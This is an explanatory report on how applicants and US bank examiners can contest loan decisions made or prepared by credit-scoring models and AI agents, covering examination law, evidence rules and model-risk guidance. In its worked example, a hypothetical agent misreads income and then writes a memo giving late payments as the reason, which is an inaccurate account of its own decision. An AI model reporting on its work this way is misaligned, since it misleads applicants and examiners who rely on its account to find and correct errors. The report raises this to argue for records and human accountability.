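# Can a bank examiner question a loan officer but not an AI agent? Contesting automated financial decisions

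## What does it mean to contest a bank's decision?

In this report, contesting a bank's decision means challenging it before someone who has the power and the information to change it. Banks decide whom to lend to, on what terms, and whose accounts to open or close. Both the customers affected and the officials who supervise banks may have reason to challenge these decisions. For a long time an employee made each one, and a customer who disliked the answer could ask that employee or a manager to reconsider. Statistical scoring now does much of this work in consumer lending, and banks are adding software that reads documents, looks up information and writes recommendations.

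### One loan, refused three ways

In an invented case, a freelancer asks her bank for a $15,000 personal loan to repair her roof. She earns about $4,200 a month, though the amount varies, and she paid her credit card late twice last year. The bank turns her down.

In one version, a loan officer decides. He reads her application and credit report, perhaps talks to her, and compares what he finds with the bank's lending policy. He signs the refusal, and she can go back next week and ask him why.

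In another version, a credit-scoring model decides. This is a statistical or machine-learning model that turns a fixed list of facts about the applicant, *x* (income, debts, late payments and so on), into a numerical score, *f(x)*. The bank has picked a cutoff, *t*, and lends if *f(x)* ≥ *t*. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) uses the example of a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80. With those numbers, she gets no loan. The same facts give the same score as long as nobody changes the model. People signed documents when they approved the model and set the cutoff, but on a loan this small, quite possibly nobody signs the refusal itself.

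In the last version, an AI agent handles the application. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text) to gather information, use tools, and take or recommend actions in several steps. This one opens her bank statements, works out her income, requests a missing page, sends the figures to the same credit-scoring model, and gets the score back. Then it writes a credit memo, a short document that sets out a borrower's finances and recommends a decision. The loan officer reads the memo, or only skims it, and signs.

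A scoring model does one calculation on a fixed list of inputs. An agent works in steps, each depending on what it has found so far, so a mistake can enter long before there is any score. If the agent misreads a statement and records $2,400 a month instead of $4,200, the scoring model then calculates correctly from the wrong number. The agent also produces sentences, which look more like reasons than a score of 0.73 does.

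### How much banks leave to each

It is hard to find out how common each version is, mostly because the surveys count all uses of AI together. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, said in a February 2026 speech that more than 85% of them use AI in some form, but we can infer very little about loans from that figure.

AI credit scoring is much rarer. For the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), supervisors met 13 banks, ten of which used AI to score credit. Those ten made up about 67% of the large banks that reported having such a system in production, so about 15 banks reported one. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of large banks in the underlying data at 110. The share that use some kind of scoring model is surely higher, because, as Singh and colleagues note, there is no agreement on whether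 logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of default, counts as AI.

At the banks in the workshops, people generally make credit decisions using a score. The exception is small retail loans, which banks automate "sometimes" according to one ECB slide and "often" according to another, so a $15,000 personal loan seems a plausible candidate. None of the 13 banks used generative AI, the kind that writes text, for credit scoring; they cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. These findings rest on what the banks told their supervisor about themselves in mid-2025, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample.

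*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI. The technology news site The Stack reported from the same survey that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and that about a quarter of those could make a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Two percent of uses were fully autonomous. These figures cover all tasks across the financial sector, so they don't measure AI use in lending specifically. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the survey is being updated, and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) says the new version asks about agents and that results should arrive by the end of the year.

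Almost all the evidence for the United States is journalism. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) describes banks moving from virtual assistants to more complex uses, including credit underwriting. AI tools now score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that haven't updated their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). The agents that reporters describe in any detail prepare and check loan files. TD's first agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, according to *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026). PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that agents at First Internet Bank of Indiana cut the compliance review of a government-backed small-business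 loan from eight to ten hours to less than one.

Accounting advisers described a similar division between AI and people in a related task, deciding how much money to set aside for bad loans. They told Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, that AI updates credit scores and collateral values while people decide the final figure, partly because the bank must be able to explain it to auditors and regulators. The word "agent" also has no agreed definition, and Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' claims of adoption sceptically.

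If software decides on the $15,000 loan in 2026, it is most likely a scoring model, and the bank's agent, if it has one, has most likely prepared the file. Preparing the file still affects the decision, because the officer who signs sees the figure in the memo, such as $2,400 a month. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person who makes the final decision may be no safeguard if they lack the authority or the ability to use more information than the system supplied.

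### Who asks why, and what they need

At least three parties might want to know why the applicant didn't get the loan. She wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and, if not, what to change before she applies again. The bank staff who test and approve its models want to find faulty ones. If the agent misread her statement, they need to know how many other statements it misread. The examiner, an official of a supervisory agency who inspects a bank's books, systems and staff, wants to judge whether the bank lends safely and legally. Examiners also have powers to get answers that applicants don't have.

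The same answer rarely serves the applicant, the reviewers and the examiner. If the bank says, "We counted your income as $2,400 a month," the applicant has just what she needs. The reviewers learn that something went wrong but not where, and the examiner learns nothing about whether the bank refuses some groups of people more often than others.

Of the three, she is the one who wants this particular decision changed, and most of the writing on contesting starts from someone in her position. The law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals in the United States should have a right to contest AI decisions, with due process (the legal tradition of fair notice and a fair hearing) as the model. American proposals had mostly aimed at whole systems, through audits and impact assessments, and they want the individual right in addition. Their design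 comes down to four requirements:

1. **Notice.** She learns that the bank has made a decision about her.
2. **Reasons specific enough to dispute.** She learns what the decision rested on, in enough detail to say "that's wrong".
3. **A forum that must listen.** Someone has to take up her challenge and answer it.
4. **Power to change the result.** If she is right, the refusal goes away.

Lyons and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Conceptualising Contestability*, which analysed submissions from people and organisations to the Australian government on its draft AI ethics framework. Respondents asked for notice of the decision, an explanation that gives grounds for a challenge, and an accessible process. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a fuller procedure by Lyons and colleagues, in which notice has two parts, one about the decision and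 one about the chance to contest it. This split is sensible because many people who know that a bank refused them don't know they can ask for a review.

Stewart opens with an applicant much like ours, whose letter gives "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio" as the reasons. She understands the letter but can't act on it, because she can't check the bank's data, try out changes or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart concludes that people need evidence as well as reasons, including a way to feed the system altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes. That goes further than Kaminski and Urban's list, and it is probably right for errors buried inside a model. For the misread bank statement, a specific letter would be enough. If it gave the reason as "$2,400 a month, from your bank statements" instead of just "Your income is too low", our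 applicant could check the figure against her own copies and dispute it.

A customer can have somewhere to contest a refusal and still get little help from it. Some banks told the ECB that they keep a "human in the loop", but in some cases this means only that an employee will explain the credit decision if the customer asks, without having to reconsider it. A reviewer who does reconsider may have no standard for what makes a refusal wrong, and may simply refuse again. Kaminski and Urban account for this problem in how they classify rights to contest. Lawmakers can write the right as a rule, with deadlines and forms fixed in advance, or as a bare standard that leaves the details for later. They can also limit it to procedure, or go further and give people the grounds on which a challenge should succeed.

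A reviewer needs information as well as authority to change the result. Alfrink and colleagues want organisations to record the model's state, its inputs and the decision rules at the time of each decision. Without that record, even a reviewer with full power to overturn a refusal can't tell what the agent read. They also concede that a human reviewer may be biased and do worse than the software, so they favour comparing the two.

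### Things that look like contesting

Suppose an applicant phones the bank, and an employee explains each factor in her score but says the decision is final. She has an explanation but no way to change the decision. This is a common outcome, since computer science also treats explanation and correction as separate problems. The 2024 paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* observes that the usual requirements for explainable systems don't include fixing the system when an explanation exposes a fault.

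If she instead writes an angry letter and gets an apology for the slow service, she has made a complaint, but nobody has discussed whether $2,400 is the right number. Alfrink and colleagues, writing in 2022, take contesting to mean engaging with the substance of the decision, in an exchange of arguments with someone who answers for it. Drawing on earlier legal work, they add that software can't take the other side of that exchange, because it can show how a result came about but not why the result was right. An AI agent today will argue the point at length, which makes it more important to know whether what it says about its own decision is true.

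An audit can fix an agent's error without helping an applicant it has already refused. An outside firm might test 50,000 decisions and find that the agent misreads one bank's statement format. The lender then corrects the problem for future applicants, but her refusal stands and she never hears about the audit. If she contests the decision instead, an officer might revise her income figure and approve the loan while the agent goes on misreading other applicants' statements.

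### The real reason and a good reason

Someone who asks why a bank made a decision could be asking for a faithful explanation or a justification. A faithful explanation identifies what caused the decision, whether or not it sounds plausible. A justification is an argument that the decision was right, and it can be sound even if it played no part in producing the decision.

Go back to the agent. It recorded $2,400, the score came back at 0.73, and it then wrote in the memo that the bank should decline because of two late card payments in the past year. The late payments are real. A careful loan officer might well have refused her over them. But suppose that the bank puts her file through the scoring model again, changing one thing at a time:

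| What the model receives | Score | Result at a cutoff of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $2,400, two late payments (the original file) | 0.73 | Refuse |
| Income of $2,400, no late payments | 0.75 | Refuse |
| Income of $4,200, two late payments (the truth) | 0.82 | Lend |

The bank would still refuse the applicant if the two late payments were removed, but it would lend to her if her income were corrected, even with the late payments. The misread income therefore caused the refusal, and the late payments cited in the memo are a justification, arguably a decent one, rather than a faithful explanation. A loan officer who simply disliked her could also cite the same late payments.

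If she believes the letter, she will spend a year paying her card on time, apply again, and be refused again if the agent makes the same mistake with her statements. A faithful explanation isn't enough on its own either. If a model marked her down for applying at three in the morning, the bank could report this accurately and she would still want to know why it should count against anyone. Alfrink and colleagues ask for both an explanation of why the system produced the decision and a justification of why the organisation considers it a good one. She needs the explanation to find factual errors and the justification to challenge the bank's standards.

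The faithful explanation matters more for the bank's reviewers and the examiner. Reviewers who rely on the memo will look for a fault in how the model treats late payments, and there isn't one. If the real reason for a refusal were illegal, such as the applicant's race, a respectable justification in the file would keep an examiner from noticing.

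## Can an examiner put questions to software as to a bank employee?

An examiner who opened the freelancer's file would find her application, a score of 0.73, a credit memo citing two late card payments, and a loan officer's signature. The file also contains the misread income, which looks like any other number. To catch the error, the examiner would have to compare the memo with the freelancer's bank statements or ask someone where the $2,400 came from. US law gives examiners strong powers to do both, but the power to question dates from a time when only people worked on loans.

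### How an examination runs

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which have federal charters, and other agencies do similar work for other banks. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to 2025, describes bank examinations in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). A team of up to a dozen people may spend six to twelve weeks on one examination. They request information, discuss with the bank what it sent and what it means, and follow up. Then they draft and redraft a report, because they have to support their assessments with analysis and documents.

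For personal loans, the request might cover the bank's lending policy, a list of the year's applications and decisions, an inventory of its models, and its internal auditors' findings. The examiners then pull a sample of files. Those who check the bank's financial safety mostly pick loans it made, because a refused loan can't default. Consumer law examiners also look at refusals, so they are more likely to come across our freelancer's application.

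An examiner who samples files is more likely to find common faults than rare ones. Suppose the agent misreads the income in 2% of files. A random sample of *n* files then has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of including at least one of them, which is about 70% for 60 files and 95% for 150. Even if the sample includes one, the examiner will find the mistake only by checking that file's statements against its memo.

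Besides reading the files, examiners interview loan officers, their managers and the people who run the models. They discuss their findings with management and report to the board the problems that the bank has to fix. They also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and in particular areas such as information technology. In August 2024, 33% of the large banks under the OCC had a poor IT rating (3 or worse), according to Hsu's speech *Evolving Bank Supervision* (2024).

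Nearly all of this is confidential, so the freelancer wouldn't hear about it. She couldn't inspect the bank herself either, because section 484 of title 12 of the US Code allows inspection of national banks only if federal law, the courts or Congress authorise it, with a narrow exception for state officials who check on unclaimed property.

### What an interview adds

An examiner who talks to the officer can ask about things that no person or program recorded in the file, such as whether he opened the bank statements or only the memo, how long he spends on each case, and when he last overruled the agent. If he says he always checks the income figure, the examiner can show him the freelancer's statement and ask what happened.

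In his speech, Hsu calls supervision a craft and compares it to investigative journalism. He argues that every supervisor does quantitative analysis, but great ones stand out from good ones by their ability to ask probing questions and draw out new information. His list of necessary skills includes curiosity, emotional intelligence and "a nose for b.s." The OCC spends heavily on teaching these skills. An examiner can take more than five years to earn a commission, and the tests include mock meetings in which agency leaders play bankers and directors. The examiners in charge of large banks have an average of 29 years at the agency.

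Hsu was describing his own staff to fellow supervisors, and he doesn't count how often an interview turned up something the files had missed. He also acknowledges that examiners fall back on checklists when they fear public blame. In the later essay, he wants automated monitoring to take over checklist items and documentation requirements, and full examinations to be kept for higher risks. Still, the basic point seems right, because a good follow-up question depends on the last answer, so nobody can write it into an information request in advance.

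Part of the craft carries over to software. An examiner can type follow-up questions to an AI agent all day, and it won't get tired or call a lawyer. Reading people doesn't carry over. An officer who goes quiet when someone asks about the bank statements has given the examiner a reason to keep asking, whereas an agent can produce a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one. (Whether loan officers' own answers are accurate is another matter.)

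### The powers, and the penalties behind them

An examiner's question has force because refusing to answer it, or lying, can cost a person something. The main US provisions are these:

| Provision | What it allows or punishes | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 U.S.C. 481 | OCC examiners may examine all the affairs of a national bank and question people under oath | The bank's "officers and agents" |
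| 12 U.S.C. 1820(c) | Federal banking agencies may take sworn testimony about the affairs or ownership of an insured bank or its affiliates | No fixed list of witnesses |
| 12 U.S.C. 1818(n) | Agencies may subpoena testimony and documents and go to court to enforce the subpoena; wilful refusal can bring up to a year in prison | Any person |
| 12 U.S.C. 1867(c) | Agencies may examine services that a bank buys in, as if the bank performed them on its own premises | Outside companies that perform the services |
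| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Up to five years in prison for a knowing and wilful false statement on something material | Anyone who makes one to a federal agency |
| 18 U.S.C. 1517 | Up to five years in prison for corruptly obstructing a bank examination | Anyone who does it |
| 12 U.S.C. 1818(e) | Removal from the bank and a ban from the industry | Officers, employees, agents and some contractors |

Examiners rarely need to put bank employees under oath. Most interviews are ordinary conversations at the bank, and the agencies keep sworn testimony mainly for formal investigations. The law on false statements applies in both settings, so a loan officer who lies in an informal interview still risks prosecution.

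Removal is harder to impose than it appears in the table. The agency has to show misconduct, such as a breach of law or an unsafe practice; a consequence, such as a loss to the bank or a gain to the person; and either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. An officer who honestly misreads $4,200 as $2,400 has nothing to fear from any of these provisions. They start to matter when an examiner asks whether he checked the figure and he knows he didn't.

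### Could "agents" include an AI agent?

Now that banks call some software an "agent", an examiner reading section 481 literally might try to question the freelancer's AI agent. The official text on govinfo reads "any of the officers and agents thereof under oath" and does not define either word in that passage. One could argue that the software qualifies because it acts for the bank, follows its instructions and does work that an employee used to do, and because courts often apply old laws to new machines.

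The argument is weak, mostly because Congress gave examiners a power to question agents under oath, so it must have meant agents who can take one. The phrase also dates back to the National Bank Act of 1864, which used almost the same words, and *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*, a guide from the early years of the Federal Reserve, prints them much as they stand today. "Agents" already has a use there, because an ordinary employee is an agent in law, so the word lets an examiner question a clerk who isn't an officer.

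Nearby laws support the same reading. In the Federal Reserve's published text, the paragraph of section 481 on banks' affiliates covers "officers, directors, employees, and agents", and the others on that list are all people. New Hampshire's examiners may question "any officer, agent, or servant" of a bank "or any other person", according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Oaths*. The word "other" makes sense only if an agent is a person too. A state law can't settle what Congress meant, but it shows how legislators use the word when they write about bank examinations. General agency law also supports this reading. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it and excludes it from being an agent.

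Winning this argument would gain examiners very little, because software can't take an oath. A more useful provision appears earlier in the same sentence of section 481, which lets examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". The software that reads loan applications is plainly part of those affairs, so examiners can inspect it whether or not it counts as an agent.

### What questioning loses, and what is left

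The oath is the first part of questioning that does not work with software. The Federal Rules of Evidence require an oath in a form meant to impress the duty to tell the truth on the witness's conscience. An AI agent can generate the words "I swear", but they have no consequences.

The penalty for lying is also lost, because nobody can fine a program, jail it or ban it from banking. The bank can switch it off, but that punishes no one. The people around it can still be punished, so an officer who passes on the agent's answer knowing it is false commits the same crime as if he had made it up. But if the agent falsely writes that it declined the freelancer over her late payments, and the officer forwards this in good faith, the examiner gets a false answer even though nobody lied. This seems to be the most serious gap, because when a person makes the decision, the one who knows best why it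 was made can also be punished for lying about it.

Examiners can narrow the gap by making a person responsible for the agent's answer. The law already does something like this with companies, which can't take an oath either. In a US civil lawsuit, one side can require a company to name someone who must testify on its behalf about what it knows or can reasonably find out. If an examiner asked the bank to have a named employee verify and sign the agent's answer, that employee would have a good reason to check the bank statements first.

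An AI agent also usually lacks personal knowledge of the decision. A witness in court may normally testify only to what they perceived themselves. If an examiner asks in March about a refusal in January, the loan officer may remember the file. The agent typically keeps nothing from the task except what the bank saved, so it answers like a new employee who has just read the file. The vendor may also have replaced the language model since January, in which case the examiner is questioning a different system. But a loan officer who handled forty applications that week may not remember the refusal either.

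The examiner can still demand the bank statements, the agent's instructions, the log of each step it took, the inputs to the scoring model, and the memo. If the log has the figure 2,400 next to a page on which the deposits add up to 4,200, the examiner can spot the error faster than in an interview. The bank can't refuse on the ground that its records might incriminate it, because the Supreme Court has long held that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The loan officer does have that privilege, so in this one respect the log is easier to get than his account.

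The examiner can also question the people who chose, tested and approved the agent, and can use every penalty in the table. The examiner can ask whether anyone tried the agent on statements from people with irregular income, and who decided that an officer could sign after reading only the memo. These people probably can't explain why the freelancer was refused, but they can explain why nobody caught the mistake. All this depends on the bank having kept the records. If nobody saved the log, a subpoena can't produce it, and the agent's own explanation may be the only account of the decision.

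### When the bank doesn't hold the model

Many banks will rent their agents. A bank might rent one from a software vendor whose product sends the applicant's documents to a third company's language model. The bank then holds the statements, the memo and perhaps a log. The vendor holds the program and its instructions, and the model's developer holds the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output.

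Section 1867(c) lets examiners follow a bank's work to the vendor that does it. The services it covers include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work, which surely includes adding up someone's income from her bank statements. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model developer performs a service for the bank if its contract is only with the vendor. Hsu says the OCC has a group of teams for technology service providers, but also that the chain keeps growing as third parties rely on fourth parties and so on. His example is Synapse, a firm that sat between roughly 100 financial technology companies and four banks. When it went bankrupt in 2024, customers lost access to more than $100 million in deposits. The failure was in payments and record-keeping and involved no AI, but it shows how much harm problems at a company that isn't a bank can cause.

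The missing internals matter more for some questions than for others. The examiner can prove that the agent misread the freelancer's statement using only the statement and the memo, both of which the bank has. They need the vendor's release history to learn whether the misreadings began with a software update in November. They would need the weights, and someone who could interpret them, to learn why the model misreads that layout, and even the developer may have no good answer.

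If the vendor won't cooperate, the examiner can still criticise the bank for relying on a system it can't check, and press it to get better terms or stop using the product. That can prevent future mistakes, but it doesn't show why a past one happened.

### Europe and Britain

The ECB cannot put people under oath, but its powers are otherwise similar. Under the 2013 regulation that made it a supervisor, it can require written or oral explanations from a bank's staff and from companies to which the bank has outsourced work. It can interview anyone else only with their consent. The power to question vendors in person is useful for examining AI agents, but it also applies only to people. If a vendor's software writes an explanation, the ECB can demand it as a document and must then check it.

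In Britain, too, an investigator appointed by the financial regulators can order people connected with a bank to attend and answer questions. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer faces up to two years in prison. Since 2016, each senior manager of a bank has also had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

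The United States has no general scheme like this, and it would help especially with AI agents. When software does the work, each employee can easily assume that someone else was checking it. With the statement of responsibilities, the examiner can call in a senior manager who can't say that the checking was another department's job. But a senior manager at a large bank won't know why one freelancer's income was put at $2,400. The examiner can make her answer for the controls, but she will have to send someone to check the log to explain the figure.

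### Machine output in court

Evidence rules don't bind examiners, who may rely on whatever they find convincing, but courts have spent longer considering how to treat statements that no person made. The American hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom, largely because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. The rule mostly doesn't apply to machine output. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker and coordinates placed on a Google Earth image by the program weren't hearsay, because the program had made the assertion and only a person can make a hearsay statement.

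The law professor Andrea Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that jurors must trust the source of some machine output, such as a thermometer's reading or an expert system's opinion, much as they must trust a human witness. A witness may lie, speak unclearly or get things wrong, and a machine's output may likewise be false because of how people designed it, hard to interpret, or the result of faulty analysis. Cross-examination would do little to reveal these flaws in a machine, so she proposes other safeguards, including access to the machine before trial, disclosure of how it works, chances to test it and impeach its output, warnings to juries and, in some cases, a requirement of supporting evidence. She thinks the right to confront witnesses should mean a meaningful chance to challenge the source, even when it is a machine.

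Federal rulemakers have drafted Rule 707, which would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the same reliability tests as an expert's testimony. Judge Richard Sullivan gave the reason at a November 2024 meeting, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. He said the technology was reaching a point where no witness could explain how the machine learns, which made the traditional tests hard to apply but didn't make the technology unreliable. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Department of Justice cast the only vote against the draft in 2025.

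The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on its draft rule. Its chair, Furman (2026), reports in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that some people saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that machine-generated evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and held it back for more study. The committee above it took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The drafters met again on October 15 but opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck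 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the whole AI project. As of December 2026, federal courts have no evidence rule written for AI, though the ordinary rule on experts still applies when an expert relies on AI output.

The stalled draft is useful to an examiner all the same, because its authors start from the premise that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined" and then work out what to check in its place. In the explanatory note that Furman attaches, they tell judges to consider:

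- whether the training data represent the kind of people in the case, and whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances
- which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators, and the other side, have had access to the system
- whether the other side has learned as much about how the process works as it would about a human expert's reasoning

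If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, but can admit it if studies establish a low error rate. That exception suits a court deciding whether a tool is accurate enough in general. It works poorly for the freelancer, because an agent that reads 98% of files correctly would probably qualify for it even though it misread hers.

The drafters concede that losing cross-examination is still "a concern" even with these checks. One replacement they mention is to impeach the output with earlier inconsistent output, as a lawyer would confront a witness who had changed his story. An examiner could try that on the agent by giving it the freelancer's statements five times. If it returned $2,400 three times and $4,200 twice, the bank's staff would have to explain the difference.

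## What do examiners ask banks about automated decisions?

If the agent interprets the same bank statements from the freelancer differently on Monday and Tuesday, an examiner can ask the bank's staff to explain, but needs some idea of what a good answer would be. The statutes on bank examination don't cover how to test a credit-scoring model or how closely to watch an AI agent. For that, examiners have relied on supervisory guidance, in which the agencies describe what they consider good practice. Guidance doesn't bind a bank the way a statute or regulation does, though for years a bank that ignored it could expect criticism in its examination report. In 2026 the federal agencies replaced their main guidance on models with a looser version that doesn't cover AI agents, and the OCC later wrote a separate guide to AI for its examiners.

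### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the older guidance in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance covers model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

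A bank that followed SR 11-7 kept a list of its models, documented how each one worked, and had people other than the developers validate it, or check that it did its job. For the model that gave our freelancer 0.73, validators would ask whether the design made sense, for instance whether one month's income is a fair measure for someone whose earnings vary. Once the model was in use, they would keep checking that its input data were accurate, that applicants still resembled the people whose data it was built on, and that its predictions matched what happened. If it gave a group of borrowers a 4% chance of default and 7% of them defaulted, the model would need fixing. The bank can't learn much about its refusals this way, because the freelancer never got the loan and nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it.

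The central idea in SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by people who are independent, competent and able to force changes. The agencies wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence:

- **Incentives.** Reviewers should be separate from the people who build the model, and the bank's pay and culture should support them when they find fault. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model by June will probably approve it by June.
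- **Competence.** They need enough technical skill to find the weak points themselves, without relying on the developers' account.
- **Influence.** They need authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers, so that something changes when they object.

This is similar to an applicant contesting a decision, since both require power and information, but here the challenger works for the bank and challenges the model. It also gives an examiner good questions to ask, such as "Which model did your reviewers last reject, and what happened to it?" Faking an answer to that is harder than producing a thick validation report, which any bank can do.

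SR 11-7 was guidance in name, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can overturn them. Banks therefore had a fair complaint about procedure.

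### What replaced it in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the OCC's examiner handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance still covers model development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products, as well as conceptual soundness and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. The agencies mainly changed which systems and banks it applies to and what happens to a bank that doesn't follow it.

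The new definition of a model is narrower than the 2011 one, which covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The method must now be "complex", mathematical theories are no longer on the list, and the definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The freelancer's credit-scoring model almost certainly still counts, though a bank with a very short scorecard could argue that it isn't complex. A rule of thumb such as refusing anyone with three late payments in a year probably doesn't count. Generative and agentic AI are out of scope because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

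In our case, the guidance covers the scoring model, which calculated correctly, but not the agent that misread $4,200 as $2,400. An examiner might still find the mistake indirectly, because the agent's income figure is an input to the scoring model, and validating a model ordinarily includes checking its inputs. But someone would have to compare the inputs with the original bank statements, because $2,400 will pass if they only check that the income is plausible.

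The agencies also expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which excludes the great majority of US banks. It may matter for a smaller bank that has unusually many models or unusually complex ones, or whose business goes beyond ordinary community banking. The OCC had already begun loosening its approach. In 2025 it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

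Finally, the agencies promise that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for not complying. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank has never validated the model it uses for personal loans. Under SR 11-7, the examiner could criticize this as a departure from the guidance, but now they need another basis. Davis Polk points out that the agencies can still act on a violation of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A model that wrongly approves thousands of borrowers might threaten a bank's safety, but one that wrongly refuses freelancers costs the bank some interest, so an examiner would more likely need to find a violation of consumer law.

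Other recent policies may make the backstop harder to use. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap policies that raise the threshold for issuing and escalating criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request mainly concerns AI-enabled threats to banks, but a higher threshold would also apply to an examiner worried about loan refusals.

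In April the agencies also said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks manage model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. It is not clear whether they had done so by December 2026. A request for information only invites comments, so it won't tell an examiner what to expect of a loan agent.

### The OCC's guide for its own examiners

On November 4, seven months after the agencies left agents out of their April guidance, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners with *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54. Federal agencies have used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean all AI since September 2026, and the term doesn't imply that the software is cleverer than people. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions first among the uses it has in mind. The framework applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, because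 the April guidance covers the rest. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks. The OCC doesn't even expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six "pillars" (purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance), and most of them describe what a bank "may" do. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) observes that in practice banks usually comply closely with this kind of document. A bank that knows what the examiner will ask has a reason to prepare an answer, but the examiner can't cite the framework against a bank whose answer is bad.

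The OCC also wants examiners to look for AI risk within the risks that banks already manage, rather than treat it as a separate category. A loan agent can add to the risk of bad lending decisions, operational failures and breaches of consumer law, for example. This approach seems sensible for the freelancer's loan, since people who understand lending are more likely than a separate AI committee to spot a wrong income. The drawback is that credit staff and operations staff might each see a mistake by the agent as the other team's problem.

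#### How much damage could it do?

The OCC suggests classifying a system less by its technical sophistication than by what could go wrong, how much agency people have given it, and how closely they oversee it. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The more serious the consequences, the stronger the case for limiting what the agent does alone and for having independent people test it.

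This principle is hard to fault, but a bank could misapply it to the loan agent. The agent's stated job is to draft a memo for a loan officer, who makes the decision, which sounds like the OCC's example of the safer system. But the agent's income figure goes straight into the scoring model, and in this case the figure decides the loan. An examiner therefore has to look beyond the agent's job description and ask what happens to each thing it produces.

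Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a longer list of factors a bank may weigh, including the effect on customers, whether the bank can reverse the decision, how well anyone can explain it, and which other systems depend on it. The loan agent should score high on that last factor. Reversibility is less clear. The bank can easily change a refusal if somebody notices the error, but by then the freelancer may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or still have a leaking roof.

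#### A person in the loop, or on it

The OCC distinguishes two ways for people to oversee a system. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves the output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead while someone with the authority and practical ability to step in monitors it. The OCC lets the bank choose how much of each it needs, depending on the volume of work, the consequences and how independently the agent acts.

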